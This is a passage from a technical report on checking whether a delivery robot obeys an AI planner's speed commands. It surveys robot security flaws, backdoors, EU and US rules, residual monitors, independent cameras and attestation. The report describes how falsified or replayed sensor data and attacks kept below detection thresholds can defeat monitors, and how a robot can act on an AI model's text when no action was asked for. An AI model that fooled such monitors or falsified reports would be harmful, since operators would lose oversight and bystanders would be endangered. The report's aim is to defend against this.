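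However, a check so close to the motors has little information about the robot's surroundings. On the delivery robot, it would receive a request for 4.8 turns a second without any indication of whether the robot was in an empty corridor, where that speed is fine, or beside a person, where it is dangerous. The operator could set a permanent limit of 1.6 turns a second. The check would then not need information about where people are, but the robot would always take two minutes to travel a 60-metre corridor instead of 40 seconds. Alternatively, the filter could send the check the current limit, signed and numbered so that the software in between cannot change it.

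The next table shows which defences would stop a change from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s at each of the four places. It assumes the second option and an attacker who cannot tamper with the check.

| Where the speed changes | SROS2 | Filter's signature, verified by the vendor's software | Check just before the motor controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the network link | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| In the middleware, before encryption | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |
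| In the vendor's software, after it verifies the signature | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
| In the motor controller | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The check before the motor controller proves only that the controller received an acceptable request. Nagaraja and colleagues describe how someone with access to the robot during maintenance could replace its firmware and alter its safety limits. This is much harder for an outsider if the motor controller accepts only firmware signed by the vendor. A dishonest vendor could still sign unsafe firmware, so to guard against that, the operator needs a limit on the motors' power or speed that the vendor's firmware cannot override.

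## What is known about robots on sale, and the rules they face

A buyer of a delivery robot usually cannot read its firmware, and the vendor's test results come from the company whose honesty is in question. Independent evidence comes mostly from security researchers who take robots apart and publish the flaws they find. Public catalogues give each flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number and usually list the affected versions and a severity score out of 10.

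Much of this evidence concerns Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that this is because researchers can easily get and afford Unitree's robots. A robot may have no published flaws only because nobody has examined it.

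### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that the G1 regularly sent data to outside servers without notifying its operator. In ten minutes of recorded traffic, the robot sent a message of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes. Each message contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of active services.

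The researchers also found channels inside the robot that carried sound, video and laser scans, but they could not confirm that any of this data reached the servers. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, lists audio and visual data among what the G1 transmits. The shorter paper's more cautious account seems better supported, but it also reports a data rate of about one megabit per second to one server, thousands of times more than the status messages need, and does not explain the difference.

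Unitree and the researchers agree that status data can leave the robots, but disagree about whether customers have properly consented. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said that its robots are offline by default, and that once a customer authorises an internet connection, a robot may send its serial number and health status to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. The researchers describe the servers as Chinese infrastructure.

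Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in these findings, because it develops the kind of AI security tool that the paper recommends. But the paper also calls the G1's security architecture "the most mature we have observed in commercial robotics". That praise needs some caution too, because a table in the paper lists a protection for the G1 that the text says the robot lacks. If the comparison is broadly right, though, many other robots are less secure.

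Flaws that let an outsider control the robot are more directly relevant to a speed limit. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave anyone within Bluetooth range full control of several Unitree models. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, confirms that the models share firmware. A hijacked robot could also take over others nearby. IEEE Spectrum reports that the two researchers had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped responding in July.

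In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, a separate model from the standard G1. Each gives an attacker full control of the computer that governs the robot's movement. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports Laflamme's warning that an attacker could disable collision detection and other safety checks on the robot, which weighs about 40 kg. One hijacked G1 could attack the next, although Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room.

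Unitree responded much better this time. In July it changed its cloud service to block the version of the Bluetooth attack that Laflamme had demonstrated, and it later paid a $5,000 reward. Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. However, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the attack still works for someone whose account is linked to the robot or who already has its key.

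It is less clear whether new firmware has fixed the flaws in the robot itself. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* and *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, each cover one flaw. Both list firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected, and neither names a fixed version. A record at HOL (2026), last changed at its source on 8 September, gives the fixed version as "Not reported". But Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked this. The update is worth installing, but it may not solve the problem.

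| CVE number | Affected robots | What an attacker could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-35027 | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | Take full control from Bluetooth range | Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most fixes |
| 2026-1442 | All models current on 26 February 2026 | Alter a firmware update that the robot would then accept | No fix listed |
| 2026-76639 | G1 EDU, up to version 1.5.2 | Take full control from a nearby network | No fixed version in the records |
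| 2026-76640 | G1 EDU, up to version 1.5.2 | Take full control from Bluetooth range | Cloud fix in July 2026; version 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack |
| 2026-115995 | Go2, versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 | Run commands on the robot | Not known to be exploited as of 24 October 2026 |

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates the last flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. A buyer therefore cannot assume that Unitree's security problems ended with the flaws discovered in 2025.

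### Poor security or deception?

The Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, is the strongest candidate for a deliberate backdoor. It came with a remote-access service that started automatically and was not mentioned in the robot's documentation. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), states that the service could give the manufacturer, or anyone else with the right key, complete remote control.

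Makris and Finisterre, who found the service, could not tell whether Unitree had intended to spy on customers or had designed it badly. US congressman John Moolenaar called it an "intentional and dangerous breach of our national security", according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree denied leaving backdoors on purpose. In a statement reproduced by TechBullion, it said the service existed only to demonstrate remote control to customers, and pointed to an online agreement that mentioned the risks. The company shut the service down in March 2025 and said newer models were unaffected.

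The public evidence shows that Unitree could take control of a customer's robot without the customer knowing that this was possible. It doesn't show that the company ever did so, or why it included the service that made this possible. Carelessness is plausible, because anyone who found the right web page could see the location of Go1 robots and their live camera feeds. Someone building a secret surveillance tool would have had good reason to protect it better.

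The operator's next step should depend on the vendor's intent. A patch may solve the problem if the vendor was careless, but a deceptive vendor could use it to introduce another deception.

None of these disclosures describes a robot that reported false speeds or behaved differently during tests. There is evidence of such behaviour in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only then. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers at West Virginia University measured far higher emissions on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. A search for ways to break into the cars might never have found the deception, because it did not depend on a break-in.

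### Robots from other companies

Flaws like Unitree's also appear in robots made elsewhere. The American company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes three flaws, one of them critical. Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app.

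One of the newer flaws lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network steer it, change its sensor settings and operate its emergency stop. Another lets an attacker disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. An operator who relied on the app to stop the robot could then be unable to stop it. INCIBE reported no solution.

Household robots have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw that let a researcher with one Shark robot vacuum control another remotely and, on some models, watch through its camera. SharkNinja fixed it through its cloud service in July 2026. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) discuss lawnmowers, powered exoskeletons and window cleaners in *Cybersecurity AI*, a later paper with the same main title as the G1 study. They argue that generative AI now lets people without specialist knowledge hack robots like these.

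A new database gives a broader picture. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched it on 2 December 2026 with help from the security company VicOne. It covers robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group's own analysis of 255 robot flaws found that:

- An attacker could use 167 of them (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything.
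- Only 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software.
- 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's judgement.

These figures describe published flaws, so they do not show what share of robots is vulnerable. "No confirmed fix" can also mean that nobody has updated the record, as may have happened with the G1 EDU. VicOne, like Alias Robotics, has a commercial interest here. Researchers from VicOne's laboratory organised the group's hacking event, according to its description on CTFtime. Still, a buyer cannot assume that a vendor has fixed a flaw just because it is public.

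### How an update can undo a test

An update can change the tracking error, so an operator has to repeat the tests after each one. Updates may come often. Mayoral-Vilches notes that Unitree advertises "Continuous OTA [over-the-air] Software Upgrade and Update" for the G1.

Repeating the 3,000 five-minute test drives from the earlier example would take 250 hours, or more than ten days of continuous driving. An operator who receives monthly updates will probably run a much shorter test, and should claim less confidence in the result.

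A G1 EDU that stays on version 1.5.2 keeps that version's known flaws, so refusing updates is not a good answer either. A sensible compromise is to turn off automatic installation, try each update on one robot in an empty area, and repeat at least the speed and stopping tests before updating the rest. An urgent security fix may justify a shorter trial, perhaps with the robot kept away from people.

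The operator also needs to know that the update came from the vendor. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* warns that Unitree's robots would accept altered firmware, although nobody has publicly shown a way to install it without the owner's knowledge. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) adds that altered firmware could contain a backdoor that survives later updates, and suggests digital signatures as a defence. AHA! did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. The older Go1 had a similar weakness: according to NVD's *CVE-2025-45467*, it checked updates only with a checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but does not prove who made the file.

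Checking the firmware version number is not enough. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could secretly stop a robot from installing new firmware. An attacker with that much control could probably also make the robot display the expected version number. Attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software a device holds, can help. But a vendor can also change how a robot works without changing its firmware. Unitree and SharkNinja both made robots safer by changing a cloud service, and a change there could also make a robot less safe.

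Mayoral-Vilches advises owners of Unitree robots to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off. The delivery robot could still use a cloud planner if it connected only to the operator's computer, which would relay messages between the robot and the planner. This setup would block status reports to the vendor and unannounced updates. It would not affect anything already in the firmware, such as code that ignores the speed limit after a certain date.

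### The US restrictions on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds, according to *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (Constantin, 2026). Equipment on the list cannot receive the FCC authorisation that almost every electronic device needs to enter the US market. The FCC also listed connected power inverters, which link equipment such as solar panels and batteries to the grid.

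US officials fear that a hostile government could spy through these devices or switch them off remotely. Part of this concern is realistic, since the Go1's hidden service allowed camera access and remote control. The evidence about the G1 is weaker, because researchers confirmed only that it sent status data.

The listing applies to robots produced in any foreign country, but Constantin argues that its real target is China. Chen (2026) reports in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* that Chinese robot makers are worried about losing the US market for future products. Another objection concerns security, because the country where a robot was made is a poor guide to how secure it is. The listing would exclude a well-protected robot from an allied country but could allow a US-built robot with all the flaws of the Vision 60 to remain on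 sale.

One advantage of a ban over inspection is that nobody has to find a hidden function in the firmware. If the main worry is that a foreign government could force a vendor to misuse its robots, even a clean inspection offers limited reassurance, since the next update could change the firmware. But the listing doesn't set requirements for how robots respond to commands. It also doesn't address an American planner that controls an American robot made by another company, and it leaves operators to secure the foreign robots they already own.

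### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU applies the same rules to a machine wherever it was made. Its Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Makers must assess a machine's risks, design it to meet essential safety requirements, keep technical documentation and declare that it complies. They can use detailed technical standards to help show compliance. For most machines, makers can assess compliance themselves, but an outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

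Several requirements apply directly to the handoff. Connecting another device, including a remote one, to a machine must not create a hazardous situation. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create such a situation. The machine must also be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of changes to that software. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload so that authorities can check compliance.

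These rules require the delivery robot's vendor to consider what happens if a connected planner sends a dangerous command. They do not require the robot to obey every safe command within a stated margin $\varepsilon$. Investigators could learn from the software log that an update preceded an accident. But the robot itself collects the evidence of changes, so a dishonest vendor could design it to omit some.

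An integrator, the company that combines equipment into a working system, takes on the maker's duties if it assembles several machines into one that works as a whole, or if it makes a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the original maker did not plan for, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require significant new protective measures. Connecting a planner through an interface that the vendor provides for this purpose would probably not qualify, but using the planner to override the vendor's speed limits might.

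The planner's developer usually has no duties under the regulation just because someone uses its model in a robot. It does have duties if it sells the planner as a safety component, meaning one intended to perform a safety function. Google's terms for ER 2 prohibit safety-critical use, so an operator could hardly present that planner as the component that keeps people safe.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

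The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, including most commercial robots. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. This duty also covers products already on sale. It does not cover flaws that researchers have found but nobody has exploited, which include many of those disclosed above.

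The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect commands and software from unauthorised changes, and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Robots that reach the market before that date are exempt from these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later.

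The act also helps with updates that invalidate tests. Makers must provide security fixes separately from new functions where technically feasible. If a product installs updates automatically, users must be able to opt out or postpone them. The delivery robot's operator could therefore test a small security fix before installing it, and could install it without also receiving a new walking or driving controller.

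This law is harder to apply when the planner and the robot come from different companies. A planner sold as software is a product in its own right. A cloud planner counts as part of the robot only if the robot needs it for one of its functions and the robot's maker developed it or is responsible for its development. The robot maker's obligations would therefore usually not cover an independent cloud planner. The maker must still take care that outside components in the robot don't weaken its security.

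The table applies the two laws to the delivery robot, on a plain reading and once both fully apply.

| Arrangement | Maker's duties under the Machinery Regulation | Maker's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sells the robot with its own planner | Vendor | Vendor |
| An integrator adds another company's planner and sells the robot under its own name | Integrator | Integrator |
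| The operator connects a cloud planner in a way the vendor planned for | Vendor, for the robot | Vendor, for the robot |
| The operator substantially modifies the robot for its own business | Operator, for the modification and whatever it affects | Vendor, for the robot as sold |

In the third arrangement, the vendor is responsible for the robot, but neither law clearly makes any one company responsible for showing that the robot's movements match the planner's commands. The operator can partly address this with a contract that requires the vendor to state a maximum tracking error, announce updates in advance and allow independent tests.

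Both laws are better suited to faulty and compromised robots than to robots whose vendors are dishonest. The Machinery Regulation requires protection against attacks by third parties, a category that excludes the vendor. A vendor that lies about compliance still breaks the law, and authorities can demand its documents, restrict sales or order a recall. That threat gives vendors a reason to be honest, but authorities must first discover the lie.

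## How to tell whether the robot did what it was told

A contract can require a vendor to keep the delivery robot within a stated tracking error, but someone still has to check whether it does. The operator knows what speed the filter commanded and needs evidence of how fast the robot actually drove. The easiest evidence to get is the robot's own report.

### Why the robot's own report is weak evidence

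The software that drives the wheels usually also calculates the reported speed, so the same mistake or deception can affect both, as the wrong wheel size did in the earlier example.

The best-known case of false readings is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) explains that it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the equipment. The operators' screens showed normal operation, and the plant's automatic alarms received the same false readings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports that a major problem directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. Up to a tenth of these centrifuges failed each year anyway, which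 probably made sabotage harder to recognise.

It can also be unclear whether a motion was commanded. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, ran 133,400 tests on four commercial robots and found that some of them moved when nobody had asked them to. On Unitree robots, they traced some of these movements to software that searches the language model's replies for text that looks like an action. In one case, a user asked a G1 humanoid for code that mentioned a punch. The model treated this as a writing task, but the robot threw a punch. A log of the actions the planner meant to request would not have contained that punch, so the operator should also record exactly what passes from the planner to the robot.

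### Comparing motion with commands

Most methods for detecting a mismatch use a *residual*, the difference between what a physical model predicts and what sensors measure. For the delivery robot, a monitor could work like this:

1. **Predict.** It calculates how fast a sound robot would be moving, given the commands so far.
2. **Measure.** It obtains the actual speed from a sensor.
3. **Subtract.** The measured speed minus the predicted speed is the residual $r$.
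4. **Accumulate.** It adds up the residuals, after subtracting a small allowance $a$ from each one for ordinary errors.
5. **Raise an alarm.** It does this when the running total $C$ exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, the total after measurement number $k$ is:

$$C_k = \max(0,\; C_{k-1} + r_k - a)$$

The total never falls below zero, so a long period of normal driving cannot build up credit that hides a later problem.

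Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s when someone steps into the corridor, and the filter commands 0.5 m/s. A working robot would slow down gradually. If its controller removes the error at the rate $\lambda = 3$ per second, as in the earlier example, its predicted speed after $t$ seconds is $0.5 + e^{-3t}$ m/s. But this robot stays at 1.5 m/s despite the command. The monitor takes ten measurements a second, with an allowance of 0.1 m/s and a threshold of 2.

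| Time after the command | Predicted speed | Measured speed | Residual | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.24 m/s | 1.50 m/s | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 s | 1.05 m/s | 1.50 m/s | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 s | 0.91 m/s | 1.50 m/s | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 s | 0.80 m/s | 1.50 m/s | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 s | 0.72 m/s | 1.50 m/s | 0.78 | 2.28 |

The alarm comes after half a second, when the robot has travelled 75 cm. A lower threshold would raise it sooner but cause more false alarms, because random measurement errors sometimes push the total over the threshold when nothing is wrong. The next table assumes that these errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The delays in the table do not include the effect of these errors, and the last column uses a standard approximation.

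| Threshold | Delay if the robot stays at 1.5 m/s | Delay if it always drives 0.2 m/s too fast | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 s | 0.9 s | 34 seconds |
| 1.4 | 0.4 s | 1.5 s | 12 minutes |
| 2.0 | 0.5 s | 2.1 s | 4 hours |
| 2.8 | 0.6 s | 2.9 s | 9 days |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 2.8 makes false alarms very rare and delays detection of the robot that ignores its commands by only 0.3 seconds, in which it travels 45 cm. Small errors are harder to deal with because the monitor takes almost three seconds to detect a robot that is 0.2 m/s too fast.

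A better sensor helps more than a better threshold. If the operator halved the measurement error, even the lowest threshold would produce a false alarm only about once every seven weeks, and the delays would stay just as short.

### Results on real robots

*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a residual monitor built for a Khepera, a small robot with two driven wheels. The monitor received position data from the wheel sensors, a laser scanner, and a motion-capture system in the room.

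Any of these sources could give false data, so the monitor tested several hypotheses in parallel, each assuming that certain sensors were reliable and the rest might not be. It selected the hypothesis that best fitted the predicted motion and used it to estimate how far the executed wheel commands differed from the planned ones.

It then compared that estimate with its expected random error. If $d$ lists the estimated deviations of the two wheels and $P$ describes the errors in those estimates, the test is:

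$$d^{\mathsf{T}} P^{-1} d \ge \text{threshold}$$

This formula tests both wheels together. The technical supplement *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots* (2018) explains that the errors in the two estimates are related, so a pair of deviations can be suspicious even when neither is suspicious alone. An alarm therefore shows that something is wrong with the drive but not which wheel is responsible.

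The monitor reported a wheel problem only if at least three of its last six tests were positive, so that it wouldn't react to every bump in the floor. The researchers ran 9 drives without an attack and 11 attack scenarios, including altered wheel commands, a jammed wheel and false position data.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack scenarios detected | 11 of 11 |
| False positives | 0.86% of moments |
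| False negatives | 0.97% of moments |
| Average delay, falsified sensor data | 0.35 seconds |
| Average delay, interference with the wheels | 0.61 seconds |

Most of the errors came from the rule about repeated positive tests, which makes the monitor slow to react when an attack starts or stops. Without that rule, the monitor would usually have detected an attack at its next measurement.

An attacker could still escape detection by changing the wheel speed by less than about 0.006 m/s, roughly an eighth of the robot's speed of 0.05 m/s. *RoboADS* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2018) later tested the approach on two types of mobile robot and again found short detection delays.

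These results assume that the planner is trustworthy, that at least one sensor gives true readings, and that the software for each sensor is isolated, so that breaking into one does not give access to the others. The first assumption is reasonable for a planner with good safety training. The other two are reasonable when an intruder gets into only one part of the robot, but they may fail if a single vendor wrote the software for every sensor.

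The quality of the remaining uncorrupted sensor also matters. When the monitor could rely only on the laser scanner, the variance of its wheel estimates was nine to ten times as high as with the motion-capture system.

A monitor also misses anything that does not affect the signals it compares. Zhang and colleagues describe two checks for the RAVEN II surgical robot. One compares the motor's torque with the joint's reported movement, and the other compares the joint's desired position with its reported position. Both may look normal when the joint accurately follows a false target. Both also rely on reported movement, so at least part of the robot's report has to be true.

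Correcting the timing between signals can greatly reduce the noise. On RAVEN II, the torque signal ran slightly ahead of the reported movement. When Zhang and colleagues aligned the two signals, the spread of the residuals fell by 55% to 70%.

Robots often behave oddly without being broken or under attack, so even an accurate monitor can annoy its users. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) warns that harmless anomalies cause many false alarms, which overload operators and lower their trust in the robot. If the delivery robot slips on a wet floor every day and each slip raises a security alarm, the operator will soon ignore the alarms, including any real ones.

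### What no calculation can detect

A monitor cannot distinguish between two situations that produce the same measurements. If a delivery robot drives at 1.5 m/s and its software falsifies every reading to match a drive at 0.5 m/s, the monitor receives the same data as it would from an honest drive at 0.5 m/s. More computing power or a better AI model would not help, because the data does not contain the information needed to tell the two drives apart.

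Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory. Let $y(x, u, t)$ be the measurements at time $t$ from a system that started in state $x$ while an attacker applied interference $u$. The attack is undetectable if some other starting state $x'$ would have produced the same measurements with no attack at all:

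$$y(x, u, t) = y(x', 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

The theory covers linear systems and assumes an extremely capable attacker, who knows the whole system and its exact state at every moment. The researchers compared three kinds of monitor:

- A static monitor checks whether the measurements at one moment agree with each other. It cannot detect an attack that changes only how the system moves.
- A dynamic monitor also knows how the system should behave over time, like the residual monitor above. Hiding from it is much harder.
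- An active monitor adds test signals of its own and checks how the system responds.

Active monitors use test signals, which exposed replayed recordings in earlier work cited by Pasqualetti and colleagues. The delivery robot's operator, for example, could slow the robot to 0.4 m/s at random moments and check that the reports show the change. A recording like the one Stuxnet played would not contain these changes. But Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that active monitors are no more powerful than dynamic ones against an attacker as capable as the one they assume. An attack can be undetectable even if the attacker does not know the test signal.

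Most real attackers know far less, so residual monitors are still worth having. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior in MIMO Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) considers one type of attack designed to leave little trace in the measurements. It proves that, under certain conditions on the system and its model, a suitable residual converges to zero when there is no attack and to the attack signal when there is one. The operator would have to check that the robot meets those conditions, and even then the residual does not help if the falsified measurements are identical to honest ones.

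A dishonest vendor resembles the attacker in the theory more closely than most intruders do, because the vendor knows the robot in detail, controls its motors and writes the software that processes its sensor readings. The operator therefore needs a measurement that the vendor's software cannot change.

### What an independent camera or position sensor changes

In *ViSTR-GP*, Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) monitored a factory arm with an overhead camera that the arm's controller could not influence. Software estimated the angles of the arm's six joints from the video and compared them with the angles the arm reported. To simulate an attack, the researchers replayed reports from a normal run while the arm moved 0.2 to 5 cm too low.

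The system detected all four sizes of deviation, and did so sooner than three simpler methods. It usually raised an alarm almost immediately even at 2 mm, a change that people could hardly see. It could do this even though its estimates of the joint angles were wrong by about 2 degrees on average, because the arm repeated the same job every time. The software could therefore learn the typical error at each point in the job from ten normal runs and allow for it.

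The delivery robot meets different people and obstacles on every trip, so a similar system would probably be less precise there. But it would not need to detect a 2 mm difference to notice a robot going three times too fast.

Aftabi and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.5% per video frame. At 30 frames a second, that is about nine false alarms a minute if every suspicious frame triggers an alarm. An operator would need to combine evidence from many frames, as the running total above does, and accept slightly slower detection.

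Simple equipment may be enough to check a speed limit. Two light beams across the corridor, five metres apart, could time the robot, which would take 10 seconds at 0.5 m/s or 3.3 seconds at 1.5 m/s. They measure only the average speed over that distance, and the result comes too late to protect someone standing between the beams. A camera or laser scanner on the wall can measure speed continuously.

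The table compares three monitors when the command is 0.5 m/s.

| What is wrong | Wheel sensors only | Several onboard sensors | Corridor camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firmware assumes the wrong wheel size, so the robot drives at 0.6 m/s | Misses it | Can detect it if another sensor measures speed well | Can detect it |
| An intruder falsifies the wheel readings and drives at 1.5 m/s | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
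| The vendor's software falsifies all onboard readings and drives at 1.5 m/s | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it while the robot is in view |

With the measurement errors and settings from the earlier example, the monitor would take about 12 seconds on average to detect the wrong wheels from outside. If the operator considers an error of 0.1 m/s acceptable, the allowance has to be larger, or a robot with an acceptable error will keep triggering the alarm.

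The guarantee now depends on trusting the camera. The camera should come from a different vendor than the robot, and it needs a computer and network connection that the robot's vendor cannot access. It also needs an accurate clock and regular checks that nobody has moved it. Someone can block its view, so the monitor should slow the robot down when data is missing.

Cameras also leave blind spots, and covering a whole building is expensive. The operator could instead attach a small speed sensor to the robot, with its own battery and radio. It would work in every corridor, though people could tamper with it more easily than with a ceiling camera. *Fingerprinting Movements of Industrial Robots for Replay Attack Detection* (Pu, He and colleagues, 2022) used electricity consumption to check the reported movements of factory robots. Microphones could also help, because a motor's sound changes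 with its movement.

Watching a robot from the outside shows what it did, but not what it was told to do. In tests on a G1 robot, Huang and colleagues found that motion capture alone detected 831 of the 1,783 events (47%) in which the robot had received a command. Of the 952 it missed, 855 were commands the robot could not execute, so there was no movement to detect. A monitor needs both the command log and the outside measurement to detect that a robot has failed to obey.

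### Can the planner be the witness?

The planner already receives images and has the instructions it gave, so it may be able to check the result itself. Hansen and Xu describe how Google tested ER 2's ability to follow a job on video. In one test, the model had to classify each frame as showing 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100% progress. It was right 57.4% of the time, better than the other models in the comparison. Random guessing would score 20% if all five levels were equally common.

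The test measures whether the model can tell roughly how much of a job is complete. On a 60-metre trip, each level would cover 12 metres, which would take the robot 24 seconds at 0.5 m/s and 8 seconds at 1.5 m/s. Even a model with a perfect score would therefore reveal the wrong speed only after the robot had passed the person. The last frame would look the same at either speed, with the parcel at the front desk.

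In another test, ER 2 had to find the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. In that time, the delivery robot covers 48 cm at the permitted speed and 1.4 metres at full speed. Google also tested whether the model could recognise success and failure in video, including spills and slips. If a faulty robot drops a parcel, the planner can use this ability to detect the failure and try again.

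These tests check whether the model understands what a video shows, but not whether it can measure a robot's speed or recognise falsified images. If the images come from the robot's own cameras, a compromised or deceptive body can control the images the planner receives. Even a perfect video model would then give the planner an accurate description of false footage.

A corridor camera would solve that problem but not the timing problem. ER 2's streaming version accepts one frame a second. If the planner located the robot to within 10 cm in each frame, its estimate of speed from two consecutive frames could be wrong by 0.2 m/s. That is accurate enough to distinguish 1.5 m/s from 0.5 m/s, but not 0.6 m/s from 0.5 m/s. Measuring over ten seconds reduces the possible error to 0.02 m/s, but by then the robot has travelled at least five metres.

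An ordinary tracking program can do the same calculation many times a second, and it cannot be misled by a sign in the corridor that reads "everything is fine". The planner is better suited to questions that allow more time and have no simple formula, such as whether the robot delivered the right parcel or why it stopped next to a fire exit. The tracking program should send its warnings to the planner, but should not need the planner's agreement to issue them.

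### What attestation proves

The operator can also use attestation to check which software the robot holds. A typical system works as follows:

1. The operator's computer sends the robot a random number that it has never used before.
2. A protected part of the robot's hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the installed software. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key.
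4. The operator's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

The random number prevents the robot from reusing an old answer. The secret key stays inside the hardware, and the operator checks the signature with the matching public key. But the operator also has to know that the public key belongs to genuine protected hardware, and usually the robot's vendor or the chip's maker vouches for that. If a dishonest vendor has a copy of the secret key, or designed the supposedly protected hardware, its software can sign any answer.

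Attestation is very useful against an intruder who has replaced the firmware, as long as the protected hardware is sound. It also helps with updates, because the operator can record the fingerprint of the version that passed its test drives and keep the robot parked if the fingerprint changes.

A matching fingerprint shows that the software is the approved version, but that version may still be unsafe. It may contain a flaw that an attacker can use without changing the stored program. The software may also read the wrong wheel size from a settings file that the fingerprint does not cover. If the vendor wrote it to ignore the speed limit after a certain date, the fingerprint will still match after that date. Independent experts could look for such code, but they would need the source code and a way to confirm that the installed program came from it.

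A robot contains several computers. Attestation of the main one does not cover the firmware in the motor controllers unless those controllers are attested too.

### Attesting a whole mission

More advanced systems provide evidence of how the software ran. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares its system to an aircraft's flight recorder. The system records the order in which important parts of a program run, the values of critical variables and the timing. The operator can then check whether an attacker diverted the program during the mission, even if the stored software never changed.

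Recording everything is impractical. The control software of the tested drone produces more than 3.1 million relevant events a second, and recording them in a straightforward way added 522% to the running time, enough to stop the drone from flying. ARI therefore divides the software into isolated compartments. It records every transfer between compartments, but records detailed events only within the critical ones.

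| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest average slowdown in the main performance tests | 17.2%, on the drone |
| Slowdown with a different division of the drone's software | 10.7% |
| Slowdown of individual tasks on a physical drone | 4% to 30%; none of the 22 exceeded its time limit |
| Time needed to check a one-hour mission | Up to 10.4 minutes |

These overheads are acceptable for many robots. But the records often reach the operator only at the end of the mission, so ARI is better suited to investigating an incident than to preventing one. Wang and colleagues assume that the hardware, the clock and the recording code are secure. They also say ARI can't confirm an attack on the sensors. If someone feeds the delivery robot a false wheel count, its software can still process it correctly.

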